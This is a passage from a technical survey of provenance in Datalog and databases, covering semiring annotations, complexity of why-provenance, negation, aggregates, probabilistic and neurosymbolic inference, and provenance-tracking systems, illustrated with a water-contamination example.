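An auditor who receives a set of base facts may want to know whether it is the support of a conclusion, meaning either that the facts are enough to derive the conclusion or that some derivation uses all of them. The auditor can check the first by running the program on those facts alone, which takes polynomial time. The second can be much harder to check.

*The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* proves that the harder question is NP-complete when rules are recursive, even if each rule has at most one derived fact in its body. No known algorithm therefore answers it quickly for every large database. Without recursion, a fixed database query can answer it. All these results assume that the program stays the same and only the database grows.

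The paper's running example uses a recursive rule to find which points are accessible. One of its five base facts makes a accessible from the start, three make b, c and d each accessible if a is, and one makes a accessible if b and c both are.

So d follows from a in one step. But b and c also follow from a, and together they lead back to a, so there are infinitely many trees for d. These trees have only two distinct sets of leaves. The tree that doesn't go through b and c uses just the starting fact for a and the fact that leads from a to d, while every other tree uses all five facts in the database.

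Five facts have only 32 subsets, so the why-provenance is finite even though the number of derivation trees can be infinite. ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL extension, raises an error when asked to evaluate why-provenance for cyclic recursion, and the error message describes the result as "genuinely infinite". That is true of the number of derivations but not of the collection of support sets. The error is still justified, because the circuit ProvSQL stores for such a query is valid only in absorptive semirings and could not be used to recover the set of all five facts.

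The proof that the problem is in NP also suggests that an auditor should ask for a derivation graph along with the set of leaves. A derivation tree can be exponentially large, but there is always a graph of polynomial size, with shared parts, that has the same leaves. The auditor can use this graph to check the set quickly.

Some trees give odd support sets even without a detour. Suppose c follows from a or from b, and d needs c twice. A tree can derive one c from a and the other from b, which makes the support set look as if d needed both. The paper calls a tree *unambiguous* if it derives every repeated fact in the same way each time. Restricting the problem to unambiguous trees removes the odd set, but the problem is still NP-complete. The restriction helps in practice because one can then translate the problem into a logical formula of manageable size for a SAT solver, a program that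 looks for values that make a formula true. Each solution gives a support set. Adding a condition that rules out that set makes the solver look for another, so a user can get a few explanations without waiting for all of them.

Minimal support sets are easier to check, and Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2024) show in *Below and Above Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* that the problem is tractable for them. An auditor with a set of 30 facts can run the program on all 30, then 30 more times with a different fact missing each time. The set is minimal if the conclusion follows in the first run and in none of the others. Listing all the minimal sets can still take exponential time. The paper also shows that recording how many times a derivation uses each fact makes the question no harder, except in one case that is PSPACE-complete.

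### Convergence and size

Absorption guarantees that the calculation stops, but a weaker condition is enough. A semiring is *p-stable* if, for every element u, adding the next power, uᵖ⁺¹, to the sum 1 + u + u² + ... + uᵖ does not change it. Absorptive semirings are the case p = 0. Fan and colleagues cite a result by Abo Khamis and others that round-by-round evaluation always stops after finitely many steps if the semiring is p-stable.

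For example, a semiring that keeps the two lowest prices instead of one is 1-stable. An official might use it to find a backup for the cheapest evidence. Suppose report 1 costs $6, report 2 costs $8 and each pipe record costs 50 cents. The two lowest prices for Contaminated(north) are then $6 and $7, but the $7 derivation also uses report 1 and adds $1 for one trip around the loop of pipes. The calculation stops, as the theorem guarantees, without finding report 2 as a backup.

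Solving all the equations in rounds is slower than necessary when only the single best value matters. For this case, Ramusat, Maniu and Senellart (2021), in *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation*, adapt Knuth's generalisation of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The algorithm settles facts in order from best value to worst. In an absorptive semiring, a longer derivation can't be better than the parts it is built from, so a settled value never changes. With the same prices, the algorithm would settle the north well at $6 and the south well at $6.50, without going round the loop of pipes.

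*Evaluating Datalog over Semirings* (2024) separates writing out the equations from solving them, and looks for ways to keep the set of equations small. For programs without recursion, the paper shows that the circuit does not need to be larger than the written-out program, up to a constant factor. It also gives a lower bound for a rule that finds the cheapest group of k stations that all have direct pipes to one another. In a network of n stations, any circuit for this rule needs a number of nodes that grows at least as fast as nᵏ. A circuit of polynomial size can therefore still be too large to store if the rule has a long body.

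Fan and colleagues study when an annotation can be written as a *formula* instead of a circuit. A formula, such as (L1 + L2)M, can use each intermediate result only once. For the Flows program, an older theorem by Karchmer and Wigderson implies that on some networks formula size must grow faster than any polynomial, although a circuit of linear size exists. Fan and colleagues extend this result to all programs whose rule bodies follow a path, as those of Flows do. Such a program has formulas of polynomial size exactly when it can match only finitely many patterns of pipes. A program that looks for routes of at most three pipes therefore has polynomial-size formulas, but one that allows routes of any length does not.

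## Negation, missing facts and aggregates

Suppose the health office keeps a list of towns with public taps, and counts a listed town as safe if it isn't exposed:

```
Safe(t) :- Listed(t), not Exposed(t)
```

Let T be the token for the town's entry on the list. With both laboratory reports and the map in the database, the town is exposed and the rule derives nothing. If the office withdraws the map, the town becomes safe.

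No provenance polynomial can record this, because withdrawing a fact never turns a sum or product of tokens from false to true. Polynomials cannot represent Doyle's out-lists for the same reason. Annotating the conclusion with T alone, without the negated condition, would mislead an auditor into thinking that the town is safe whatever the laboratory finds.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

In 2010, Floris Geerts and Antonella Poggi proposed adding a third operation to the semiring, called *monus*. It uses the order from the discussion of recursive rules, in which a ≤ b means that adding something to a gives b. Then a − b is the smallest c for which a ≤ b + c. For the natural numbers, 5 − 3 is 2 and 3 − 5 is 0. For true and false, a − b means "a and not b". The safe town gets the annotation

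```
T − (L1 + L2)M
```

With all four tokens true, this is false. Setting M to false leaves T.

The minus sign has to stay in the expression until the tokens have values. Provenance polynomials have their own monus, which subtracts coefficients term by term. But T, L1M and L2M are different terms, so nothing is subtracted from T and the result is just T. Geerts and Poggi therefore proposed a larger set of expressions in which the subtraction remains a symbol.

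Monus can also give odd results with duplicates. If the list contains the town three times and the database has one copy of everything else, the annotation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the exposed town still counts as safe. This is the usual way to subtract one table with duplicates from another, but it isn't what the rule means.

### Identities that difference breaks

The semiring laws came from identities between queries, so one can ask which identities a subtraction should satisfy. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, list five that hold for ordinary tables both with and without duplicates:

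| Identity between queries | Law for annotations |
|---|---|
| R − R = ∅ | a − a = 0 |
| ∅ − R = ∅ | 0 − a = 0 |
| R ∪ (S − R) = S ∪ (R − S) | a + (b − a) = b + (a − b) |
| R − (S ∪ Q) = (R − S) − Q | a − (b + c) = (a − b) − c |
| R ⋈ (S − Q) = (R ⋈ S) − (R ⋈ Q) | a · (b − c) = a · b − a · c |

When the order is a partial order, monus is the only operation that satisfies the first four laws. In some semirings monus breaks the fifth law, so no definition of difference can satisfy all five laws in every semiring.

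Security clearances are one of the semirings where this happens. There, a − b equals a if a is open to more readers than b, and otherwise 0, which means that nobody may see the row. Suppose the town's listing is public, its exposure is confidential, and a table of contact addresses is confidential too. The office wants the addresses of safe towns:

- *Subtract first.* Public minus confidential is public. Joining the safe town with its address makes the row confidential.
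- *Join first.* The listing with the address is confidential, and so is the exposure with the address. Confidential minus confidential is 0.

A query optimiser could pick either plan. The second gives the right answer, because readers with confidential clearance can see that the town is exposed, and readers without it can't see the address.

For clearances, Amsterdamer and colleagues recommend annotating each row with the full set of clearance levels that may see it, and using set difference. Both plans then return no addresses. These annotations take more space. Also, the conclusion that the town is safe is visible only to people without clearance, who can't see the map.

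Other definitions break other laws. One that allows negative numbers breaks the second and third laws. Another treats the subtracted row as a yes-or-no condition, so the town keeps its full annotation if it isn't exposed and loses it entirely if it is. This gives the intended answer for the town listed three times, but it breaks the third law.

The 2011 paper was too optimistic about polynomials and why-provenance, which it lists among the semirings that satisfy the fifth law. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, give computer-checked proofs that neither does. For polynomials, a single token x is enough. The polynomial x has no constant term to subtract from, so x − 1 = x, and the two sides of the law differ:

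```
(x + 1) · (x − 1)         = (x + 1) · x          = x² + x
(x + 1) · x − (x + 1) · 1 = (x² + x) − (x + 1)   = x²
```

### A token for each absence

*Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic* (Grädel and Tannen, 2024) expands a 2017 preprint that avoids subtraction by giving the absence of a fact its own token. The map entry has two tokens, M for its presence and not-M for its absence. Their product is 0 because a database can't both contain and lack the same fact.

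Their method first moves every "not" inwards until it applies only to base facts. The town is *not* exposed if the map doesn't show the well supplying it, or if neither report found solvent. As before, "or" becomes addition and "and" becomes multiplication, which gives Safe(town) the annotation

```
T · (not-M + not-L1 · not-L2)
```

Multiplying this out gives two terms, and each is an explanation. The town is safe because it is on the list and the map doesn't connect it to the well, or because it is on the list and neither report found solvent.

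In any actual database, one token of each pair is 0. When the reports and the map are present, all three "not" tokens are 0, so the annotation is 0 too. If the office withdraws the map, the annotation becomes T · not-M. If the laboratory then withdraws both reports, the second term also becomes nonzero, and the conclusion no longer depends on the map alone.

To follow such changes, the office has to store the general expression. Grädel and Tannen warn that setting the token of a deleted fact to 0 isn't enough if the system stored only the annotation for the current database. That annotation no longer contains not-M, so it can't show that the town becomes safe.

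An absence can also have its own score. Suppose the map entry and both reports are missing. The office has a confidence of 0.9 in the town's listing, 0.7 that the missing map entry means there is no pipe, and 0.8 and 0.5 for the two missing reports. The best explanation scores 0.9 × max(0.7, 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. With monus, missing evidence has the value 0, so the score would be 0.9 regardless of how thorough the search was.

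The method covers all of first-order logic, which combines "and", "or" and "not" with "for all" and "there exists". A "for all" becomes a product over every object, so someone has to fix a finite set of objects in advance. They must also choose which absences to track. An untracked absence has the annotation 1 and never appears in an explanation. The expression for Safe(town) assumes that there are only two possible reports and one well. If a third laboratory might have tested the water, its missing report won't appear in the explanation unless someone gave that absence a token.

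Researchers still disagree about whether paired tokens or monus is the better approach. In *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026), Badia, Noguera and colleagues, including Tannen, use paired tokens and find monus expressions "less perspicuous" than polynomials. Sen and colleagues, whose database system uses monus, consider paired tokens harder to implement.

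Badia and colleagues also have a result in favour of paired tokens. It concerns the problem of deciding whether the annotations from one query are always less than or equal to those from another. For single-rule queries with paired-token polynomials, this problem remains NP-complete when negated facts are allowed, whereas in ordinary databases negation moves it into a class that researchers believe is harder.

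### Why a conclusion is missing

Suppose a resident asks why the nearby village isn't on the list of exposed places. The polynomial for Exposed(village) is 0, which gives no reason. Paired tokens can provide one, because the statement that the village is not exposed has an annotation too. If V stands for a map entry showing that the well supplies the village, this annotation is

```
not-V + not-L1 · not-L2
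```

Both reports are in the database, so the second term is 0 and only not-V remains. The village isn't on the list because no map entry connects it to the well.

The same calculation finds *repairs*, which are changes to the database that would produce the missing conclusion. The statement that the town is not safe has the annotation not-T + (L1 + L2)M. Since the town is on the list, not-T is 0, so deleting either the map entry (M) or both reports (L1 and L2) would produce the conclusion that the town is safe. The same deletions remove the conclusion that it is exposed. They change only what can be derived from the database and do not make the water any safer.

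Some repairs also add facts. Grädel and Tannen give an example with one-way links between three points, a, b and c. A point is *dominant* if it has a link to each of the others and neither has a link back. The database is supposed to contain at least one dominant point, but it has none. There are four minimal explanations, each combining a reason why a isn't dominant with a reason why b isn't. There are two minimal repairs:

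- Add a link from a to b and delete the one from b to a, which makes a dominant.
- Add a link from b to c and delete the one from c to b, which makes b dominant.

To choose between them, Grädel and Tannen assign penalties to the evidence for the new conclusion: 20 for an added link, 15 for a deleted one, and 5 or 10 for each fact that was already true. The penalties total 45 for the first repair and 50 for the second.

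### Totals and averages

Aggregates such as totals cause a similar problem. Suppose report 1 lists 20 positive samples and report 2 lists 10. A query that adds them returns 30. If the laboratory withdraws report 1, the answer changes to 10 rather than disappearing.

Annotating whole rows can't capture aggregates such as the maximum. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) prove this in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* with a table containing only the values 10 and 20. The maximum is 10 only if the row with 20 is absent, so the annotation of the answer 10 must become false when the token for the row with 20 becomes true. A polynomial can't do this.

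With negation, one could store a separate row for each possible total: 30 if both reports are present, 20 if only the first is, and 10 if only the second is. But 20 reports can have more than a million different totals. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead put the annotations inside the value:

```
L1 ⊗ 20 + L2 ⊗ 10
```

The symbol ⊗ pairs an annotation with a number. If the annotations are numbers of copies, it works like ordinary multiplication. An average needs two such expressions, one for the total and one for the count, which is L1 ⊗ 1 + L2 ⊗ 1:

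| Change | Total | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 + 10 = 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Report 1 withdrawn | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Report 2 withdrawn | 20 + 0 = 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Second copy of report 1 added | 40 + 10 = 50 | 3 | 16.7 |

The row that holds the total also needs an annotation. Each well has one such row however many reports there are, so the annotation is δ(L1 + L2), where δ turns any positive count into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged.

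These paired values form a *semimodule*, which resembles a space of vectors with annotations as the multipliers. Its laws include a ⊗ (m + n) = a ⊗ m + a ⊗ n and (a + b) ⊗ m = a ⊗ m + b ⊗ m. They rule out some combinations of annotation and aggregate. If the annotations are only true and false, then 1 + 1 = 1, and

```
1 ⊗ 4 = 1 ⊗ (2 + 2) = 1 ⊗ 2 + 1 ⊗ 2 = (1 + 1) ⊗ 2 = 1 ⊗ 2
```

so the totals 4 and 2 become indistinguishable. The same happens with minimal support sets and clearances. Maximums and minimums are safe, because repeating a value doesn't change them. Polynomials work for totals too, since they keep count of derivations.

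To compute totals that depend on the reader's clearance, Amsterdamer and colleagues build a semiring that combines clearance levels with counts. If report 1 is secret and report 2 is public, a reader with secret clearance gets 30, and everyone else gets 10.

### Conditions on totals

Take again the stricter health office, which requires at least two positive reports on a well. In SQL, such a condition on an aggregate goes in a HAVING clause. Suppose there is also a third report, L3. The 2011 construction annotates the well with an unresolved comparison:

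```
[L1 ⊗ 1 + L2 ⊗ 1 + L3 ⊗ 1 ≥ 2]
```

Once the tokens have counts, the comparison becomes 1 or 0. For Boolean functions of the tokens, which databases use to calculate probabilities, the comparison remains a symbol. The yes-or-no definition of difference also comes from this construction. It multiplies T by a comparison that tests whether the exposure is 0.

Sen and colleagues give the comparison a value in any commutative semiring with monus. They consider each set of reports that might be present, multiply the annotations of those reports, and then multiply by 1 minus the sum of the others. Adding up the sets that meet the condition gives the well's annotation:

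| Reports present | Annotation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | L1 · L2 · (1 − L3) |
| 1 and 3 | L1 · L3 · (1 − L2) |
| 2 and 3 | L2 · L3 · (1 − L1) |
| All three | L1 · L2 · L3 |

For Boolean functions, the sum simplifies to L1·L2 + L1·L3 + L2·L3. The definition works for any aggregate function, including averages and functions that depend on row order.

A query can also express the condition without an aggregate, by joining the table of reports with itself to find pairs of different reports on the same well. This gives L1·L2 + L1·L3 + L2·L3 directly. For conditions on counts, Sen and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the semiring is absorptive and satisfies the fifth law for difference. Boolean functions and best-derivation scores between 0 and 1 meet both requirements. For "at least" conditions, absorption alone is enough.

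Elsewhere the methods can give different counts. With one copy of each of the three reports, the definition based on possible sets gives the well a count of 1, because only the full set has a nonzero annotation. The self-join gives 3, one for each pair. Both counts are reasonable, since the HAVING query returns the well once.

The results for clearances are more troubling. Suppose a well has two reports, both secret, and the query asks for wells with *exactly* one report. Readers with secret clearance see two reports and readers without it see none, so the well shouldn't appear for anyone. The self-join method subtracts secret from secret and correctly gets 0. Under the new definition, the set that contains only report 1 has the annotation secret · (public − secret), which is secret. The well would therefore appear to readers with secret clearance, even though they can see both reports. Sen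 and colleagues regard such mismatches as unavoidable, because outside Boolean provenance an annotation depends on how the query is written.

Each additional report doubles the number of possible sets. For some fixed HAVING queries, even deciding whether the annotation is nonzero is NP-complete. For the condition "at least two" in an absorptive semiring, it is enough to consider pairs of reports.

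Sen and colleagues tested their method in ProvSQL on about 1.6 million objects detected in 239,377 images, searching for images with at least a minimum number of refrigerators. Building the annotations took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds for every minimum tested. The self-join was faster for minimums up to four but 106 times slower at 15, mainly because the database was slow to plan the joins. No image had more than 13 refrigerators, so the experiment doesn't test how the method performs on large groups.

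Aggregates of aggregates still have no agreed definition. Suppose the office wants to know how many wells have one report, how many have two, and so on. The query must count each well's reports and then group the wells by that count. But the count is an expression whose value changes when the laboratory withdraws a report, so a well doesn't belong to any fixed group. Sen and colleagues reject queries that group or aggregate the results of another aggregation. The 2011 construction allows them, but its answers contain comparisons nested inside other totals, and these comparisons can't be resolved until the tokens have suitable values, such as counts.

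## From support records to probabilities and learned facts

Suppose the health office gives report 1 a 0.9 chance of being correct, report 2 a 0.6 chance and the map a 0.8 chance, and that the three are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the others. The office wants the probability that the correct facts are enough to derive the town's exposure.

The annotation is L1·M + L2·M. Substituting the probabilities gives 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.2, which can't be a probability, because the sum double-counts the cases where both reports are correct. The formula for independent alternatives gives 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.48) = 0.8544. This is also wrong, since the conclusion can't be more probable than the map, which every derivation needs. The two derivations aren't independent, because an error in the map invalidates both.

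The correct method goes through the possible combinations of correct and incorrect facts. The conclusion follows in three of the eight:

| Correct facts | Probability |
|---|---|
| L1, L2 and M | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 |
| L1 and M, but not L2 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 |
| L2 and M, but not L1 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048 |
| Total | 0.768 |

Forty tokens have more than a trillion combinations. Evaluating a polynomial in a semiring takes one pass through its circuit, but this doesn't work for probabilities, because the probability of "A or B" depends on how much A and B overlap, which can't be determined from their separate probabilities.

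### Event tables, safe queries and hard queries

In the 1990s, Fuhr and Rölleke, and separately Zimányi, kept the information about overlap by annotating rows with events and calculating probabilities only at the end. Green and colleagues apply this to their running example, with a probability of 0.5 for row r and 0.1 for row s. The event for the answer (d, e) simplifies to r, so the answer's probability is 0.5. Treating its three derivations as independent would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.76.

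Event tables only postpone the difficult step. In 2004, Dalvi and Suciu showed that for some queries the database can calculate with probabilities directly if it picks the right plan. To find the exposed town, it can first drop the report numbers, which gives the well a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, and then join with the map, which gives 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768. Joining first produces the same polynomial but the wrong probability, 0.8544, because the database then combines two results that share a token. A plan that never combines such results is *safe*, and a query that has a safe plan is a safe query. Dalvi and Suciu's algorithm finds a safe plan if there is one, for the class of queries it covers.

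Other queries have no safe plan. Suppose an official asks whether any town with a school is exposed. Wells 1 and 2 both supply towns A and B, and the records of which towns have schools are uncertain too. With W for a well's contamination, S for a map entry, and A and B for the school records, the annotation is

```
W1·S1A·A + W1·S1B·B + W2·S2A·A + W2·S2B·B
```

A and B each appear twice if the terms are grouped by well, and W1 and W2 each appear twice if they are grouped by town. Four terms are still easy to work out by hand, but Dalvi and Suciu proved that queries with this pattern are #P-hard. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the probability of a conclusion is the fraction of all token combinations that derive it, so calculating it means counting those combinations. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem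 would prove that P = NP. In 2012, Dalvi and Suciu extended the result to all queries built from selections, projections, joins and unions, proving that each is either solvable in polynomial time or #P-hard.

Senellart calls direct calculation *extensional* and calculation from a stored annotation *intensional*. A safe plan is fast, but it returns only the number 0.768, so a reader can't tell that the conclusion depends entirely on the map.

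### Compiling an annotation

Knowledge compilation rewrites an annotation into an equivalent form whose probability is easy to calculate. A common target is d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. It has three requirements: the parts of an "and" share no tokens, at most one part of an "or" can be true at a time, and "not" applies only to single tokens. One can then multiply at every "and" and add at every "or". For the town, this gives

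```
M and (L1 or (not L1 and L2))
0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.768
```

Darwiche described this form in 2001, in a paper whose title names truth maintenance as an application. To use the form, ProvSQL translates its provenance circuit into a list of conditions and passes the list to an existing compiler.

The compiled form takes one pass to evaluate, and the office can change a probability and evaluate the form again. But the form is not a list of reasons, because the part "not L1 and L2" only prevents double counting. An auditor who read that part as a reason would mistakenly think that the conclusion needed report 1 to be wrong.

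Compilation can also fail, because the compiled form may be exponentially larger than the annotation. The rules of a 9 × 9 Sudoku amount to 810 conditions, each requiring two cells to differ. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can turn them into a circuit of manageable size in reasonable time. Senellart lists ways around the problem, including using special structure in the queries or data. Drawing random combinations of facts and counting how often the conclusion follows always works, but it is fairly slow.

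### Facts proposed by a neural network

ProbLog, a language from 2007, attaches probabilities to the facts of a logic program and calculates the exact probability of a conclusion. DeepProbLog, from 2018, takes those probabilities from a neural network. In a standard test, the program receives images of handwritten digits. The network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and rules add the digits. The training data contains the correct total but not the individual digits.

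To train the network, the system must work out how a small change in each of its outputs would change the probability of the correct total. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, build this into the semiring. Their language, Scallop, extends Datalog, and each annotation can carry derivatives along with a probability. The user chooses how to combine annotations. Applied to the contamination and exposure rules, four of the choices give these results:

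| Method | Probability of exposure | Derivative for L1 | for L2 | for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiplication, and addition capped at 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Keep the most probable derivation | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Keep the two most probable derivations | 0.768 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The last two rows use *top-k proofs*, which keep at most the k most probable derivations of each derived fact. Scallop then calculates the exact probability that at least one of those derivations holds. With k = 1, the result for the town is the best-derivation score, and the derivative for L2 is 0, so a network that had read report 2 would learn nothing from this example.

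Li and colleagues tested Scallop on eight applications with images, video and text. A larger k makes the final calculation much slower, as the training times on the digit task show:

| Digits to add | k = 3 | k = 10 | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 s | 185 s | 21,430 s |
| 3 | 71 s | 1,430 s | 30,898 s |
| 4 | 77 s | 4,329 s | timed out |

The times are for one pass through the training data. Li and colleagues recommend starting with k = 3, although they describe k = 1 as the default. In a maze game in which the program sees only an image, Scallop succeeded 99.4% of the time after 50 training games, while a purely neural player succeeded 84.9% of the time after 50,000. Much of this advantage comes from Scallop being given the rules of the game, which the neural player had to learn.

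### What truncation does to a record

With k = 1, the record for the town's exposure contains only L1 and M. An auditor who sets L1 to 0 gets 0 and wrongly concludes that the warning depends on report 1. The second report and the map still support it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Running the program again without report 1 would find that derivation, but then the stored record has saved no work.

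The error is small here, 0.72 instead of 0.768, but it can be large when many low-probability derivations together make a conclusion likely. If a town draws on 20 wells, each with an independent 0.1 chance of contamination, the chance that at least one is contaminated is 0.88. With k = 3, the system computes 0.27.

Scallop also truncates at every intermediate fact, so it may discard the best derivation of the final conclusion. Suppose the office alerts the second laboratory when the well is contaminated and report 2 is correct. Report 2 alone is enough for both conditions. With k = 1, however, Scallop has already dropped report 2 from the contamination fact's record because report 1 is more probable. The alert's record becomes {L1, L2}, which includes report 1 unnecessarily and has a probability of 0.54 instead of 0.6. The factorization theorem doesn't rule out this error, because truncation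 breaks the distributive law.

If the rules contain no "not", every set in a truncated record is a real support set, and the probability is never too high. Negation removes both guarantees. Suppose the map's probability is 0.95 and the town is certainly on the list of towns with public taps. The record for Exposed(town) keeps only L1·M. Its negation is "not L1, or not M", and the more probable part is "not L1", at 0.1. Scallop would therefore record that the town is safe if report 1 is wrong. This is not a real support set, because the town is still exposed if report 2 and the map are correct. The correct probability that the town is safe is 0.088, not 0.1.

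### Faster systems and certified bounds

Several successors mainly make the calculation faster. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs Scallop programs on graphics processors, with a reported average speedup of 5.3 times. In five of its six test tasks that involve probabilities, it keeps a single derivation per fact. According to the paper, one derivation is enough for many programs. That may be true for accuracy, but the resulting records have all the faults of k = 1. *DOLPHIN* (Naik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) handles the symbols on an ordinary processor and the probabilities on a graphics processor. On five of its eight harder benchmarks, the systems it was compared with failed to finish training in 10 hours, while *DOLPHIN* needed at most 5.5 hours.

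Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, object that k limits the number of derivations and not the error, which depends on how much probability the discarded ones had. Their method splits the possible combinations into regions and keeps an upper and a lower bound. For the town, it could proceed like this:

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| If M is wrong, the conclusion fails | 0 | 0.8 |
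| If M and L1 are correct, it holds | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| If M is correct and both reports are wrong, it fails | 0.72 | 0.768 |
| If M and L2 are correct and L1 is wrong, it holds | 0.768 | 0.768 |

A user who stops after the third row knows the answer is between 0.72 and 0.8. With k = 1, Scallop would report 0.72 without indicating the possible error.

Valentin and colleagues tested this on sums of two numbers with several handwritten digits each. The table gives the share of correct answers after training:

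| Method | 2 digits each | 3 digits each | 4 digits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0% | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, top-k | 82.6% | 75.2% | timed out |
| A-NeSI, which trains a network to estimate the probabilities | 89.5% | 78.0% | 65.8% |

With four digits, stopping early reduced the reasoning time per example from 6.1 seconds to 0.27. The comparison with A-NeSI favours DPNL because every method was trained only briefly. A-NeSI's developers reported 92.6% for four digits after much longer training. On another task, identifying plants from their leaves, Scallop scored 77% with both exact and truncated reasoning.

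DPNL is fast partly because it does not build a complete support record, so it gives the probability of a conclusion without listing what the conclusion depends on. *DeepProofLog* (2025) points out that most earlier research took the derivations as given and only tried to speed up the probability calculation. It assigns probabilities to derivations instead of to combinations of facts, so its results measure something different from the 0.768 above.

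High accuracy on a task doesn't mean the probabilities are right. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* examines the shortcut of treating conditions as independent even when they share facts, the same mistake that produced 0.8544. On Sudoku, this shortcut gave an estimate of roughly zero valid grids, when there are about 6.67 × 10²¹. Networks trained with it still recognised close to 99% of the digits in Sudoku images. The shortcut did much worse on long sums, where the calculations for neighbouring digits must use the same carry.

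The paper's own method compresses the conditions while preserving most of their connections. Its estimates were often orders of magnitude closer to the correct values. But some heavily compressed versions couldn't reliably distinguish valid Sudoku grids from invalid ones, even though their counts of valid grids were about right.

### What a network's token stands for

Suppose the office scans report 1, and a network reads the scan and gives "solvent found" a probability of 0.9. L1 now stands for that output. The support record shows which conclusions use it, but has no tokens for the pixels of the scan, the network or the images that trained it. If 500 training images turn out to have the wrong labels, the office has no token for them to set to 0. It would have to retrain the network, and the new network might give different probabilities for every report.

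The missing tokens also affect the probability of the conclusion. If the same network reads both reports with a confidence of 0.9 and its errors are independent, the probability of the town's exposure is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. If a flaw in its training makes it misread both reports or neither, the correct probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The record has the same tokens in both cases. DPNL assumes that the outputs for a given input are independent, and Valentin and colleagues mention newer models that drop this assumption.

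One image can also have several tokens. An image of a handwritten digit has ten, one for each possible reading, and at most one can be correct. Withdrawing the image means setting all ten to 0, so the system has to record which tokens came from it. Scallop lets a programmer declare facts mutually exclusive, which affects the probabilities but doesn't record which image the facts came from.

A token's name may not even match what the network has learned. A network trained to check Sudoku grids from final answers alone could read every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3 and still judge every grid correctly, because swapping two digits throughout a grid doesn't affect whether it is valid. For this reason, *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* ignores such swaps when it scores digit recognition on that task. This network's support records would list a 3 in a cell where the image shows a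 5.

Even with correctly named facts, the network is often the weakest part. Li and colleagues found that most of Scallop's errors came from inaccurate network outputs. In a task about family relationships, the language model correctly extracted only 84.69% of the relationships from the text.

The office could give the network its own token and attach that token to every fact the network proposes, as de Kleer recommended for rules that someone might retract. Scallop does something similar for uncertain rules by adding an extra fact to the rule's body. The office's record would then show which conclusions could no longer be derived if the office stopped trusting the network, but not which of them depend on a particular training image.

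## Database systems that record provenance and what it costs

A health office with millions of records needs software to track its annotations, and recording them takes time and disk space. Eager recording happens during the query and slows every query, although nobody will question most of the answers. Lazy tracing finds the evidence for an answer only when someone asks for it, and by then the source data may have changed. Several systems combine the two by recording a small amount of information during the query and working out the rest later.

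### From Trio to ProvSQL

Trio, from 2006, managed uncertain data and kept the lineage of each row. Orchestra, from 2007, let organisations share data between databases with different table layouts. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen helped develop Orchestra, which was an early implementation of their provenance semirings.

Perm, from 2009, stores no annotations. When a user asks for the provenance of a query, Perm rewrites the SQL so that each answer arrives with the source rows behind it. If an answer has several derivations, Perm repeats it. For the exposed town, it would return two rows:

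| Answer | From FoundSolvent | From Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| town | report 1, well | well, town |
| town | report 2, well | well, town |

Each row of Perm's output is one support set, unless the query computes a total. If report 1 lists 20 positive samples and report 2 lists 10, a query for the total returns 30 twice, once beside each report. The total depends on both reports, so the two rows together form one support set and aren't alternatives. Because Perm uses the same layout in both cases, a reader has to know the query to interpret the result.

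GProM, from the same research group, also rewrites queries, but it runs as a separate program between the user and the database. It therefore works with several database systems, including PostgreSQL and Oracle.

Many of these systems no longer run. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, report that Trio needs a version of PostgreSQL from before 2010 and that Perm is an unmaintained, modified copy of such a version. Nobody can compile Orchestra now, because some components it needs were on servers that have disappeared. GProM is still maintained.

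In work by Zhao and colleagues, Soufflé, a fast Datalog engine, attaches a small proof annotation to each fact as it derives it. When a user asks about a fact, Soufflé uses these annotations to build a minimal derivation tree piece by piece. On Doop, a framework for analysing Java programs, recording the annotations increased running time by a factor of about 1.27 and memory use by a factor of 1.45. The overhead is low partly because Soufflé doesn't record every derivation. For example, if a well has 50 positive reports, the tree showing that it is contaminated contains only one of them.

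| System | What it stores | When it computes the support of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trio | Uncertain rows and their lineage | While the query runs |
| Orchestra | Derivations of the shared data | While it copies data between databases |
| Perm, GProM | Nothing, unless the user saves the result | While the query runs, if the user asks for provenance |
| Soufflé | A proof annotation for each derived fact | On request |
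| ProvSQL | A token for each row, and a circuit | The circuit while the query runs, and values such as counts or scores on request |

### The "provenance tax" in 2018

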